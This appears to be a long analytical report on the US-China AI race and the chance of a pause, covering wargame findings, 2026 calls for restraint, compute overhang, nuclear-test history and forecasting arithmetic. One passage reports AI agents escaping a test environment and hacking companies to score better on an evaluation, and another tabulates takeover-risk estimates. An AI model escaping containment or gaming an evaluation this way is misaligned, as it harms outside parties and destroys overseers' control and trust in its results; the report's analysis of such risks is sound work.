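One reader objected that controlling large data centres may not be enough, because if researchers keep sharing ideas, someone may discover an algorithm efficient enough to run superhuman AI on modest hardware. The reader wanted governments to treat advanced AI knowledge like military secrets, with Chinese and American officials stationed in each other's labs.

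The project replied that Plan A does try to slow the discovery of better algorithms. It was open to stricter limits if there were political will for them, but worried that restricting what researchers may say would make it harder for the public to judge AI's risks. Another reader thought the danger was small because about 90 percent of algorithmic progress depends on large amounts of computing power. If so, limits on data centres would also slow the search for new algorithms.

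Secrecy has another problem. If Chinese and American officials both learned of an extremely efficient algorithm, each government could run it without the other finding out. Another participant in the discussion asked how the deal would survive that. Both governments would have to fear the AI so much that neither would use it, even knowing the other could do so secretly. This condition is much harder to meet than the one in Gan's inspection game, where a moderate chance of detection can be enough. The reader who had proposed secrecy conceded that it would mainly buy time.

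Another objection is that chips build up under the plan. In the scenario, progress comes mostly from more computing power while governments hold back new algorithms. If someone then finds a much better algorithm, far more chips are available to run it than if governments had limited chips instead. Gan's response window shrinks for a similar reason. One critic therefore preferred a version of Plan A that restricts the chip supply and lets algorithm research continue, and thought this alone might gain 15 to 30 years in many cases.

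I find this the most serious objection because it applies even if everyone keeps the agreement for years. Its weakness is that having fewer chips also reduces the benefits of ordinary AI, which could make governments less willing to stay in the deal.

Readers of the blog Astral Codex Ten objected that a slowdown would delay useful inventions, with little gain in safety if AI was going to progress slowly anyway. One reader guessed the project would reply that mishandling a slow transition is less bad than mishandling a fast one. That argument is reasonable, but its strength depends on how likely a fast takeoff is, and the project's own forecasts have moved by years.

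A scenario can also affect the decisions it describes. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), Vice President JD Vance read *AI 2027*. If leaders slow down because they read a story about a race, the story's forecast becomes less accurate.

### Playing the race

*Intelligence Rising* is a tabletop exercise in which people play the leaders of states and AI companies. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) reviews 43 games played from September 2020 to July 2024, totaling almost 200 hours. Most games had 8 to 12 players.

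Two of the four teams play the governments of the United States and China, and the other two play technology companies, such as Microsoft and Tencent. In each turn, which covers two years, a team chooses up to two policy actions of almost any kind and divides its research effort among the technologies on a chart. All the teams commit before learning what the others have done, and they can keep their choices secret. A facilitator then works out what happens, sometimes with dice.

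The chart ends at "radically transformative AI", which would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did. When a team deploys it, a dice roll determines whether it is safe. Safety research improves the odds, but takes effort that the team could have spent on developing the AI sooner. Teams can win by building up political, military or cyber power, and everyone loses if the world ends in disaster.

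Gruetzemacher and colleagues mostly report how often things happened in words, not counts:

| What happened | How often |
|---|---|
| **Companies raced each other when research was public** | almost always |
| **States raced through the companies they backed** | most games |
| **States raced directly, often by taking over companies** | a large minority |
| **The side that was behind attacked to stop the leader** | quite a few games |
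| **Teams agreed to slow down or develop the AI together** | few games |
| **At least one party broke such an agreement** | usually |
| **A team delayed deployment because of imminent safety concerns** | never |

The last result is striking because facilitators explicitly gave the deploying team the option to wait in almost all games. Company players often spent earlier turns urging governments to take safety seriously, then cut corners on safety near the end.

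Cooperation usually came too late. In the middle of a game, companies might set up a joint safety organisation or a partnership with their government. Serious talks between the United States and China often began only when one side was close to finishing, and time pressure usually prevented a satisfactory deal. Hurried agreements often collapsed into cyberattacks or military conflict in the closing minutes. The best outcomes came when players recognised the problem early, built trust over several turns and included strong verification in their agreements.

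Some governments also took firm action on AI safety early, then turned to other goals while the companies kept advancing. American elections could undo an agreement, especially when power passed from a Democrat to a Republican, though this depended heavily on how the players portrayed the new president.

Theft was common throughout the games, and stolen research could wipe out a lead in the final turn. In about a third of the more recent games, chips were the main reason China acted against Taiwan. A blockade or invasion of the island caused a chip shortage that slowed AI development without stopping it. Unlike a negotiated pause, the shortage also made the world less stable and the rivals less trusting.

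### How the rules shape the results

The designers built some of these results into the game. They set it up so that companies would race ahead and cause problems unless governments acted early, which made it likely that governments would usually be behind. When teams signed a treaty, the facilitator could ask each one privately whether it wanted to cheat, and made cheating easier if the teams had put little work into verification. The high rate of defection is still informative because players chose to cheat, but the question may have given some of them the idea.

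Several teams often reached the most advanced AI on the final turn, which Gruetzemacher and colleagues describe as "winners take all rather than winner takes all". But each turn covers two years, so teams that finish 20 months apart can be counted in the same turn. A six-month lead, a 60-day waiting period and a year-long pause are all shorter than a single turn, so the game provides little evidence about the measures that governments and labs are debating now.

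Players may also become more reckless when they know the session is nearly over. As in the last round of a repeated game, they have little reason to protect a future they won't play, and they want to see how the story ends. A real chief executive deciding whether to deploy would have to live with the result.

The players were not a random sample. Groups mostly heard about the game by word of mouth, and five of the games took place at conferences of the effective altruism movement, where many people worry about AI risk. In at least 25 games, more than half the players worked in AI development or governance or were training to. One might expect such people to be unusually cautious, which makes it more worrying that no team waited. But players who have read a lot about AI races may also imitate what they have read.

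Nearly half of the games were in Britain, and the rest were in the United States, a few European countries and Singapore, or online. The finding that China behaved more consistently than the United States, and often more responsibly, may therefore mainly reflect what people outside China imagine its leaders would do. It is much weaker evidence about China's government than the deployment finding is about the kind of people who work on AI.

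The record is also limited, because the three facilitators had filled in report forms for only 17 of the 43 games. They helped design the game, ran it and wrote the study with a colleague who organised their recollections. They acknowledge these limits and that they regularly exchanged experiences, so their judgements aren't independent.

Newer exercises have fed into the written scenarios. The AI Futures Project runs its own tabletop exercise, and used wargames or tabletop exercises to prepare both *AI 2027* and *AI 2040*. If rivals race in both a scenario and a wargame, the two results may reflect the same people's assumptions. *Intelligence Rising* gained a chart of possible AI policies in 2023, but Gruetzemacher and colleagues excluded the games that used it from their study. In the games they did study, government players often struggled to think of effective rules. Players might choose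 a pause more often if they could pick it from a list.

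## How racing pressure and the chance of a pause drive each other

Most of the models above vary either the race or the pause and hold the other fixed. In Gan's model, the follower keeps to its plans when the leader stops, and in the AI Futures Model, the user decides whether a pause happens. In reality, a faster race changes the odds of a pause, and the prospect of a pause can change the race before any pause begins.

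### How a faster race can bring a pause

Fast progress can cause incidents, which alarm people and lead them to demand restraint. The best evidence for this comes from comparing 2023 with 2026. In March 2023, thousands of scientists, executives and others signed an open letter asking AI labs to stop training their largest models for six months. No leading lab stopped. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought*, the organisers of a debate on pausing later that year couldn't find anyone to defend the six-month proposal, although many participants had signed the letter. Most people thought the labs needed more than six months to prepare their next big training runs anyway.

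The 2026 calls for a pause came from inside the labs and followed specific events. In April, Anthropic disclosed that its unreleased Claude Mythos model could find and exploit security flaws that had gone unnoticed for nearly two decades. According to Axios, no frontier lab had openly asked for a way to coordinate a pause worldwide until Anthropic did so in June. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped a test environment and hacked at least two companies to score better on an evaluation. Altman said the breach forced OpenAI to pause its model training. The employees' letter appeared soon afterwards.

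Martin, in *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, gives three reasons why the September calls had so much more effect on public debate: the hack, Anthropic's report that some users had tried to use its models for research that could help build bioweapons, and scientists' warnings, which had accumulated as more people saw for themselves what AI could do. The speed of the race is not itself one of these reasons, so a slower race with the same accidents might have caused the same alarm, only later.

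Whether faster AI development makes a pause more likely depends on how many incidents each step of progress brings. In an invented example, decisive AI is 36 months away at the present speed, the hazard of a frightening incident is 5 percent a month, and governments need 12 months after the first incident to agree on a pause. Only an incident in the first 24 months leaves them enough time, so the cumulative hazard is 1.2 and the chance of a pause is 70 percent. At double speed, AI is 18 months away and only incidents in the first six months count. If the monthly hazard also doubles, the cumulative hazard is 0.6 and the chance of a pause falls to 45 percent. If haste also doubles the number of incidents per step, the monthly hazard quadruples and the chance stays at 70 percent.

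| Race speed | Months in which an incident is in time | Chance of a pause if hazard rises in proportion to speed | Chance of a pause if hazard rises with the square of speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| **0.5** | 60 | 78% | 53% |
| **1** | 24 | 70% | 70% |
| **1.5** | 12 | 59% | 74% |
| **2** | 6 | 45% | 70% |
| **3** | 0 | 0% | 0% |

If the number of incidents per unit of progress stays fixed, a faster race always makes a pause less likely, because the same incidents happen with less time to react. A faster race makes a pause more likely only if hurrying causes additional accidents or if the speed itself alarms people, and even then only up to a point. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares political institutions to Treebeard, the Tolkien character who takes a whole day to say hello. If preparation let governments respond in six months instead of 12, doubling the speed of the race would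 lower the chance of a pause in the third column from 78 to 70 percent, rather than from 70 to 45 percent.

### How a faster race can prevent one

Stopping puts a lab at a greater disadvantage when its rivals are close. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Amodei called Anthropic's six-week delay very substantial because American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks is nearly half of a three-month lead but only about an eighth of a year's lead. Investors add to the pressure not to stop. AI stocks fell after the September calls, when both Anthropic and OpenAI were preparing to sell shares to the public. But Anthropic announced its delay less than two weeks after its stock market debut, so this pressure didn't rule out a short delay.

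In September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the United States couldn't pause because "the Chinese won't pause", and that nothing else would matter if China pulled ahead, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. Later that month, President Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports.

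Rivalry also makes an offer of restraint look like a trick, especially if it comes with tighter chip controls on China, as Amodei's did in September. Ma Jihua, a Chinese telecoms analyst whom Qi quotes, thought that American firms had become nervous because Chinese models were improving fast, and that each firm hoped its rivals would hold back while it carried on.

Competition between labs in the same country, however, can increase demand for a joint pause. A lab that can't risk stopping alone has good reason to ask its government to stop everyone, and within 24 hours of Amodei's essay the leaders of OpenAI, Google and xAI had agreed with its call for a slowdown. But asking commits a lab to little, and Alex Bores, a New York legislator, pointed out that OpenAI had tried to weaken or defeat state proposals for mandatory outside audits. The United States and China can't make the same request,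 because no government has authority over both.

### Causes that move both

Racing pressure and the chance of a pause can also be correlated because a third factor affects both. If relations between Washington and Beijing improve, each government may feel less need to hurry and find it easier to negotiate. Slower races would then coincide with more pauses, even if neither affected the other.

A faster takeoff than expected would speed up the race and leave less time for talks, but it would also increase alarm, so its overall effect on a pause is unclear. Greater fear of catastrophe usually favours restraint, but in Tan's model it can make a state hurry if that state thinks it is more careful than its rival. A breakthrough can make both the prize and the danger look larger. For example, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which it presented as a leap towards AGI, within days of its chief scientist,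 Jakub Pachocki, writing that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at maximum speed for much longer.

US-China relations are hard to treat as a single cause because some parts can improve while others get worse. Trump and Xi Jinping met three times in 2026 and extended their trade truce. But on the day of their November meeting in Shenzhen, a new American rule further restricting China's access to advanced chips took effect, according to AsiaOne's *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026).

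### Before a pause begins

A credible joint pause removes the main reason to hurry, because a developer that knows its rivals have stopped no longer has to cut corners to keep up. Partial restraint could spread in the same way. The AI Futures Project suggests that the United States could tighten its limit on AI risk if China adopted similar regulation, and relax it if China sped up. Under such a rule, an acceleration in one country would spread to the other as easily as a slowdown.

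If only some countries pause, the rest may speed up. In the 2023 debate, Nora Belrose argued that governments outside a pause would encourage AI investment in order to leap ahead, and that the least cautious researchers would go to work in those countries.

Even a joint pause can speed up the race in the months before it starts, because it would preserve a small advantage that rivals would otherwise soon match. The more likely developers think a pause is, the more reason they have to get ahead before it begins. Suppose an advantage lasts three months during a race, and a joint pause would preserve it for another 24. A developer that sees no chance of a pause expects three months of benefit from getting ahead. At a 10 percent chance, it expects 3 + 0.1 × 24 = 5.4 months, and at 50 percent it expects 15.

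The AI Futures Project warns that if a pause required labs to devote all their computing power to customers, they might generate training data early and save it for later. But a lab that expects a long pause may order fewer chips, since it couldn't use them for training, and this would slow the race.

There is no good evidence yet on which effect is larger for AI, because no lab has faced a credible date for a binding pause. A government could reduce the rush by starting the pause soon after announcing it, or by basing each company's limits on its position at an earlier date. The AI Futures Project thinks Washington could order a domestic pause with little setup time, which would leave companies less time to rush. An agreement with China would take longer to arrange, and companies would know about it in advance.

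### When the pause ends

Chips accumulate during a pause unless governments limit them. If computing power doubles every six months, it grows 16-fold (2⁴) during a two-year pause. If research speed grows with the square root of computing power, as in Gan's model, research restarts at four times its earlier speed.

The jump shortens the dangerous period. In Gan's example, a takeoff that begins immediately lasts 18 months. With the same growth in chips, a takeoff that begins after a two-year pause lasts about six and a half months, so society has roughly a third as long to react once it starts. The takeoff ends in month 30.5 instead of month 18, so the pause delays the end by only about 12.5 months. If the stock of chips had stayed the same during the pause, the takeoff would have run at its original speed.

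People in the 2023 debate called this stored-up potential a compute overhang, and some thought it made a simple pause worse than no pause. That conclusion is too strong if researchers use the two years to make AI safer. The size of the jump also depends on continued investment. If computing power doubled only once a year, the same pause would leave four times as much computing power, and research would restart at twice its earlier speed.

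A gradual exit would remove much of the danger. After the two-year pause, a lab that could use only a sixteenth of its available research computing would restart at its original speed, and regulators could then raise the share slowly. Belrose doubted that governments would manage this, because political pressure to lift the whole pause at once would grow as outside countries caught up. A gradual exit also requires the agreement to survive, since both sides can switch on all their computing if it collapses.

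### Mutually assured compute destruction

The AI Futures Project calls unused computing power "dry tinder" because it could fuel a very fast takeoff if an agreement dissolved. As a remedy, *AI 2040* proposes mutually assured compute destruction. If the deal breaks down, the United States and China each destroy the computing power the other has built since the deal began. Each might hold a kill switch for the other's chips. The plan also puts American data centres in Mongolia, presumably so that China could reach them. Two members of the project discuss the reasons for this location in the podcast episode *Buying Into the Singularity*.

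In the two-year example, each side goes from one unit of computing power to 16. Destroying the 15 new units would return research to its original speed. It would also discourage a breakout, because a country that ended the deal in order to use its chips would lose most of them.

Under this arrangement, both sides agree in advance to keep their own chips vulnerable, whereas under mutual assured AI malfunction, states would have to sabotage a rival's project against its will. Striking first also gains a side less if its victim can still trigger the switch on the attacker's chips.

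Hidden chips are a serious weakness. If one country has secretly built an extra unit, it has 17 units against 16 while the deal lasts, an advantage of 6 percent. After the destruction, it has two units against one. The mechanism that makes open cheating unprofitable therefore makes hidden chips much more valuable, just when inspections have ended. Chips in countries outside the agreement would gain value in the same way.

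Better algorithms would also survive. If algorithms developed during the pause made each chip three times as useful, the single remaining unit would do the work of three. Under Plan A this knowledge would be public, so neither side would have an advantage, but the race would still restart faster than it had stopped.

By the time the deal failed, companies and public services might depend on the chips, which a hacked switch or a false alarm could shut down. A government could also threaten to use its switch in a dispute about something else, such as Taiwan. The other side might not believe the threat if the government feared the economic damage too much to use the switch. Capping chip production, as Scher and colleagues' draft treaty allows, would leave less to destroy, but also less computing power for ordinary uses.

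The AI Futures Project thinks the mechanism matters less for domestic pacing, which couldn't last as long.

### Calls, voluntary steps and binding limits

Much of the apparent momentum towards a pause in 2026 consisted of calls for one, which forecasters have to distinguish from anything that slowed development.

| Kind of step | Examples | Direct effect on frontier progress |
|---|---|---|
| **Calls** | 2023 open letter; employees' letter of July 2026; Amodei's essay of September 2026 | None |
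| **Voluntary steps** | OpenAI's training pause after the July breach; Anthropic's six-week delay and 14-day wait | Small |
| **Binding limits on speed** | None by early December 2026 | None |

OpenAI's pause seems to have done it little harm. By mid-September it had released GPT-6 Astra and revealed a stronger unreleased model that had solved one of the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics. Anthropic called for binding rules alongside its own steps. In the November essay, Amodei proposed legislation that included speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better versions of itself without human guidance.

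Talks between the two governments produced less. Before the September summit, *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), from the think tank Center for American Progress, urged them to discuss pacing. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) notes that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement. The summit did establish a regular dialogue on AI and the channel for reporting incidents. China called the dialogue an "important pathway" for advancing AI, according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026).

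In November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the United States and China expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. According to *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026), the plans contained no commitment to slow development. A week later, officials hadn't said publicly who would staff the incident channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

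AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that after the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent presented the agreement on human involvement in military decisions as a major achievement. He added that competition between the two countries wouldn't affect it and that American labs had to keep their lead. Governments can apparently agree on such a rule because it doesn't restrict the AI race.

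The incident channel could still help bring about a later pause, because if both governments learn of an accident quickly, both may want to stop at the same time. But each would have to report failures that could embarrass its own labs or reveal how advanced they were, and nothing announced so far requires it to.

### The nuclear test moratorium

The United States and the Soviet Union, though rivals, once stopped nuclear testing together. In 1954, fallout from an American hydrogen bomb test sickened the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, and public demand for a test ban grew. In August 1958, President Eisenhower offered to suspend American tests from the end of October if the Soviet Union also refrained from testing. The United States then carried out 37 tests in the seven weeks before the deadline. The Soviet Union, which had announced its own halt in March, resumed testing that autumn.

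The moratorium that followed lasted almost three years, without a treaty or inspections. In September 1961 the Soviet Union broke it and set off more than 50 explosions in about two months, including the largest bomb ever tested. The Soviets had evidently prepared while the moratorium was in force. The United States resumed underground tests within two weeks but didn't return to testing in the atmosphere until April 1962. That year the nuclear powers conducted 178 tests, more than in any other year.

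In October 1962 the Cuban missile crisis brought the United States and the Soviet Union close to nuclear war. They agreed on a hotline in June 1963, and in August they and Britain signed a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water.

The sequence includes a rush of tests before the pause, another after it, and a lasting limit after a frightening event. But other causes also contributed. The Soviet Union resumed testing during a crisis over Berlin, weeks after the Berlin Wall went up, and France had begun testing in 1960 without joining the moratorium. Bad relations could explain both why the pause collapsed and why a burst of tests followed. The Cuban crisis probably made the leaders more eager for a treaty, but their governments had been negotiating over testing since 1958.

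The treaty also left out underground tests, partly because the two sides couldn't agree on how many inspections to allow. Both kept testing underground for decades, so fallout fell sharply while weapons development went on. An AI agreement that limited large training runs but not research into algorithms could have a similar result.

Matthew Barnett, another participant in the 2023 debate, cited the ban on above-ground nuclear tests as a supposedly temporary moratorium that became permanent. But the temporary moratorium collapsed, and the lasting ban was a separate treaty with no end date.

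### Why these cases don't settle the sign

The relationship between racing speed and the chance of a pause depends partly on what counts as a pause. From 2023 to 2026, AI progress sped up and calls for restraint multiplied, which suggests a positive correlation. There were no binding limits during that period, so their correlation with racing speed can't be measured. The history of nuclear testing includes examples of both positive and negative relationships. In 1961 a burst of testing accompanied the end of a pause, but in 1963 a treaty followed the busiest year of testing ever.

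Two cases would be weak evidence even if they agreed. If race speed had no effect and each case were equally likely to point either way, the two would still agree half the time. People also choose historical examples because something memorable happened, so they are likely to overlook rivalries in which fear rose and governments did nothing.

Race speed and alarm both rose after 2023, but so did investment, the number of people using AI and much else, so it is hard to infer from that timeline how race speed and the chance of a pause are correlated. A forecaster needs to compare possible futures and judge whether a pause would be more likely if the race in 2027 turned out faster than expected than if it turned out slower. Only one of those futures will happen, so the historical record can't supply the comparison. The judgment depends on how quickly governments could act after an incident,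 how far they trust each other and how much time a faster race would leave them. Different answers can make the correlation positive or negative.

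## How the correlation changes a forecast

A forecaster can work out how much the correlation between racing and pausing matters without knowing its sign. The following example uses numbers invented for this report. A fast race and a slow race are equally likely, and the overall chance of a pause is 30 percent. A pause lowers the risk of catastrophe from 60 to 20 percent in a fast race, and from 20 to 10 percent in a slow one.

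If a pause is equally likely in both races, the risk is 0.7 × 60 + 0.3 × 20 = 48 percent in the fast race and 0.7 × 20 + 0.3 × 10 = 17 percent in the slow one. The overall risk is the average, 32.5 percent.

If pauses happen only in fast races and the overall chance of a pause is still 30 percent, 60 percent of fast races must include one. The risk in a fast race then falls to 0.4 × 60 + 0.6 × 20 = 36 percent, the risk in a slow race is 20 percent, and the average is 28 percent. If pauses happen only in slow races, the risk is 60 percent in a fast race and 14 percent in a slow one, and the average is 37 percent.

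Three forecasters could therefore agree on the chance of a fast race, the chance of a pause and all four risks, yet reach overall figures as far apart as 28 and 37 percent.

### The covariance rule

For each possible future, let *q* be the chance of a pause, *r* the risk without one, and *b* the amount by which a pause would lower that risk. The risk in that future is *r* − *qb*. Writing E for the average over all futures,

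overall risk = E[r] − E[qb].

Covariance measures whether two quantities tend to be high in the same futures. The covariance of *q* and *b* is E[*qb*] − E[*q*]E[*b*], so

overall risk = (E[r] − E[q]E[b]) − Cov(q, b).

A forecaster who assumes independence gets the part in brackets, which in the illustration is 40 − 0.3 × 25, or 32.5 percent. The covariance is +4.5 points if pauses happen only in fast races and −4.5 points if they happen only in slow ones.

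When there are just two futures and they are equally likely, the covariance is

(q_fast − q_slow) × (b_fast − b_slow) / 4.

With these numbers, the largest possible correction is 4.5 points. If the chance of a pause is 40 percent in a fast race and 20 percent in a slow one, the correction is only 1.5 points. Errors in the risk estimates can easily change the forecast by more than that. For example, if the risk in a fast race without a pause is 70 percent instead of 60, the independent figure rises by 3.5 points.

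The correlation's effect depends on how much risk a pause removes in each kind of race, which may be small even where the risk is large. Suppose a pause in a fast race comes so late that it lowers the risk only from 60 to 55 percent. Pauses then remove more risk in slow races, and the overall risk is 38.5 percent if they all happen in fast races but 37 percent if they all happen in slow ones. If a pause removed the same amount of risk in every race, the correlation wouldn't affect the overall risk.

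Governments can try to make the covariance positive by choosing rules that have the most effect when the danger is greatest. The AI Futures Project suggests a waiting period of perhaps nine months before a new model may help with AI research, and notes that this has "larger effects in worlds where takeoff is fast and therefore more risky". People who doubt that AI will rapidly improve itself may also accept the rule, since they would expect it to change little. But in Gan's model, *b* can be negative for such a rule when a foreign rival is racing. A rule that has the most effect in those futures makes the forecast worse.

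### Scenario grids

Scenario planners often draw a two-by-two grid and write a story for each of its four boxes. With race speed on one axis and a pause on the other, the illustration gives these probabilities:

| | Pause unrelated to speed | Pauses only in fast races | Pauses only in slow races |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Fast race, pause** | 15% | 30% | 0% |
| **Fast race, no pause** | 35% | 20% | 50% |
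| **Slow race, pause** | 15% | 0% | 30% |
| **Slow race, no pause** | 35% | 50% | 20% |

The probability of the most dangerous box, a fast race without a pause, can be anywhere from 20 to 50 percent. Leaving probabilities off the grid can also mislead readers, who may assume that all four boxes are equally likely. That would raise the chance of a pause from 30 to 50 percent.

Planners can first check assumptions in pairs and remove any box whose assumptions contradict each other. But most of the correlations in question are too weak to rule out a combination. A pause in a very fast race may be unlikely without being impossible, and a planner who keeps that box still has to decide how much weight to give it.

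### A pause that comes in time

A second illustration, made for this text, treats the start of a pause and a developer finishing the race as competing hazards, meaning that whichever happens first prevents the other. At race speed *v*, the hazard that a developer finishes is 0.2*v* a year, and the hazard that a pause begins is 0.1*v*^*k* a year. The exponent *k* measures how strongly the chance of a pause responds to speed.

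If both hazards stay constant, the probability that the pause comes first is its share of the total hazard:

P = 0.1v^k / (0.1v^k + 0.2v) = 1 / (1 + 2v^(1−k)).

| Race speed | k = 0.5 | k = 1 | k = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **0.5** | 41% | 33% | 26% |
| **1** | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| **2** | 26% | 33% | 41% |
| **4** | 20% | 33% | 50% |

At *k* = 0.5, quadrupling the speed doubles the hazard of a pause, from 0.1 to 0.2 a year, but quadruples the hazard of finishing, from 0.2 to 0.8. The chance of a pause in time therefore falls from 33 to 20 percent. Racing can thus make a pause more likely in any given month but less likely to come in time. At *k* = 1.5, the hazard of a pause grows faster than the hazard of finishing, and the chance of a pause in time rises from 33 to 50 percent.

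The deadline in a forecasting question can determine whether a faster race appears to raise or lower the chance of a pause. With *k* = 0.5, the chance that a pause begins within a year, before anyone finishes, is 8.6 percent at speed 1 and 12.6 percent at speed 4. Over more than about three years, the slower race has the higher chance of a pause. A forecaster who answers only questions about next year might wrongly conclude that a faster race makes a pause more likely.

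Averaging the hazards before combining them also gives the wrong answer. If speeds 1 and 4 are equally likely and *k* is 0.5, the chance of a pause in time is the average of 33 and 20 percent, or about 27 percent. Averaging the hazards first gives 0.15 for a pause and 0.5 for finishing, which puts the chance at 23 percent. When *k* is 1.5, the same method gives 47 percent instead of 42.

Constant hazards make the illustration easy to solve, but they leave out the time governments need to act. In the earlier example, where governments took 12 months to respond to an incident, a pause became impossible at triple speed, whereas with constant hazards its probability never reaches zero. The illustration also ends when a pause begins. A real pause might collapse and the race resume, so a fuller model would add a hazard for that.

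### Dates with two peaks

Forecasters often give dates for advanced AI on the assumption that nobody deliberately slows down. Lifland and colleagues put the chance of TED-AI before 2028 at 35 to 65 percent on roughly that assumption, and Jurkovic's date for superintelligence also depends on it. To predict when advanced AI will actually arrive, a forecaster also needs to estimate the chance, length and timing of a pause.

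Suppose that, without a pause, AI is equally likely to arrive at any time in 2027 or 2028, and that there is a 30 percent chance of a pause that postpones it by five years. The forecast then has two peaks:

| | 2027 | 2028 | 2032 | 2033 | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **No pause** | 50% | 50% | 0% | 0% | end of 2027 |
| **Pause equally likely in either case** | 35% | 35% | 15% | 15% | June 2028 |
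| **Pause only if AI would have come in 2027** | 20% | 50% | 30% | 0% | August 2028 |
| **Pause only if AI would have come in 2028** | 50% | 20% | 0% | 30% | end of 2027 |

The average arrival date is mid-2029 in all three cases with a pause, even though AI has no chance of arriving then. The median is more useful, but in the last row a 30 percent chance of a five-year pause doesn't change it. A government preparing for AI in 2027 would want to know whether the chance of AI arriving that year is 20 or 50 percent, which depends entirely on the correlation.

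Oscar, in *Expert forecasters estimate a 19% chance of deliberate pacing delaying TED-AI*, makes this kind of adjustment with real forecasts. The funder Macroscopic Ventures commissioned a panel from the Swift Centre, a forecasting organisation, to estimate how long deliberate pacing would delay TED-AI. The panel's combined answers imply a mean delay of about eight months and a median of about four. Oscar adds delays drawn from this forecast to the AI Futures Project's timelines without pacing, which makes the median date for TED-AI seven to nine months later.

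This adjustment assumes that pacing is equally likely on every timeline. Oscar expects it to be less likely on short timelines, because the lack of time would outweigh the extra alarm. If that's right, the adjustment delays the earliest dates too much and the latest dates too little, and TED-AI in 2027 would be more likely than in the adjusted forecast.

### Correlation and cause

A correlation across possible futures can differ from the effect a pause would have in one of them. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, explains the difference with an election. If a bad economy helps the Democrats win, the economy may be bad after they win even if voting for them doesn't harm it. Prediction markets can't settle the causal question because they can pay out only on observed events.

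Comparing futures with and without a pause can be misleading in the same way. In the first illustration, a pause would lower the risk by 25 points on average. But if pauses happen only in fast races, the risk is 20 percent in futures with a pause and 31 percent in those without, so a pause seems to remove only 11 points. If they happen only in slow races, the risk is 10 percent with a pause and 49 percent without, so a pause seems to remove 39 points, even though its actual benefit in each kind of race is the same as before.

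Oscar raises a related problem with adding up risks. Dangerous futures are more likely to include major warning shots, which lead to major pacing. Futures without pacing are therefore somewhat safer than one would expect, and a forecaster who ignores this will overestimate the total risk.

Adding the weighted risks works if the forecaster uses the right risks. If pauses happen only in fast races, 0.3 × 20 + 0.7 × 31.4 gives the correct total of 28 percent. A forecaster who mistakenly uses 15 percent for the futures with a pause and 40 percent for those without one gets the independent figure of 32.5 percent. The 40 percent is the risk that the average future would face if nobody could pause.

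The same question arises for forecasts that rank futures by political will. Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, describes five levels of effort to prevent an AI takeover. The estimated risk ranges from 7 percent under Plan A, with strong international cooperation and about ten years for safety work, to 75 percent under Plan E, with almost no dedicated effort. Charbel Raphael posted a table that multiplies the risk under each plan by the plan's probability:

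| Plan | Probability | Takeover risk | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 5% | 7% | 0.35 points |
| **B** | 10% | 13% | 1.30 points |
| **C** | 25% | 20% | 5.00 points |
| **D** | 45% | 45% | 20.25 points |
| **E** | 15% | 75% | 11.25 points |

The total is about 38 percent. It is correct if 75 percent is the risk in the futures where governments and companies do almost nothing. But they may do almost nothing partly because AI seems to be under control. If the 75 percent instead describes what would happen in a typical future if no one made any effort, it is too high for this calculation. The 7 percent may be too low, since strong cooperation probably requires AI to look dangerous first.

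Race speed and pauses can be correlated even if neither affects the other, because US-China relations can affect both. Suppose relations are equally likely to be good or bad, and race speed and pauses are otherwise unrelated. When relations are good, a fast race has a 30 percent chance and a pause has a 50 percent chance. When relations are bad, a fast race has a 70 percent chance and a pause has a 10 percent chance.

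The overall chance of a fast race is still 50 percent, and the overall chance of a pause is still 30 percent. But a pause happens in 38 percent of slow races and 22 percent of fast ones, because a slow race is a sign of good relations. With the risks from the first illustration, the total risk is 33.7 percent.

Someone who observes a slow race should therefore raise their estimate of a pause from 30 to 38 percent. If a government slows its labs by law without improving relations, the chance of a pause in this example would stay at 30 percent, because the law changes the speed of the race but not the cause of pauses.

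### Asking the causal question

A forecaster can get closer to a causal forecast by adding more conditions. As Alexander describes it, the forecaster could hold the economy, a war and other relevant facts fixed, and change only who wins the election. For AI, this would mean comparing a fast and a slow race with the same relations between governments, recent accidents and public opinion.

Ten yes-or-no variables give 1,024 combinations, far too many for a human panel. AI forecasters could answer them all, and they now match or beat the best people on ordinary forecasting questions. But AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year ago. The researchers Alexander spoke to thought the systems had improved since then but were still behind the best human forecasters on conditional questions.

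The institute is testing causal forecasts with *Freeciv*, a strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved position, change one thing and play on. Researchers can't replay the AI race this way. Human and AI forecasters also have a poor record on AI. In the summer of 2026, they gave a 5 percent chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem that year, and OpenAI's model soon solved one.

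### Methods that include the correlation

Several existing methods can represent the link between racing and pausing:

| Method | What it needs | What it captures | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Cross-impact analysis** | The chance of each event, alone and given each of the others | Links between pairs of events | Timing, and effects that need three or more events together |
| **Bayesian network** | A diagram of causes, with probabilities for each event | Common causes, and the difference between observing and intervening | Feedback, unless the diagram repeats for each period |
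| **Monte Carlo simulation with correlated inputs** | A range for each quantity and the correlations between them | The full spread of outcomes | The direction of cause, and links that change sign |
| **Competing hazards** | The hazards of a pause and of finishing at each speed | Which event comes first | Why anyone pauses |
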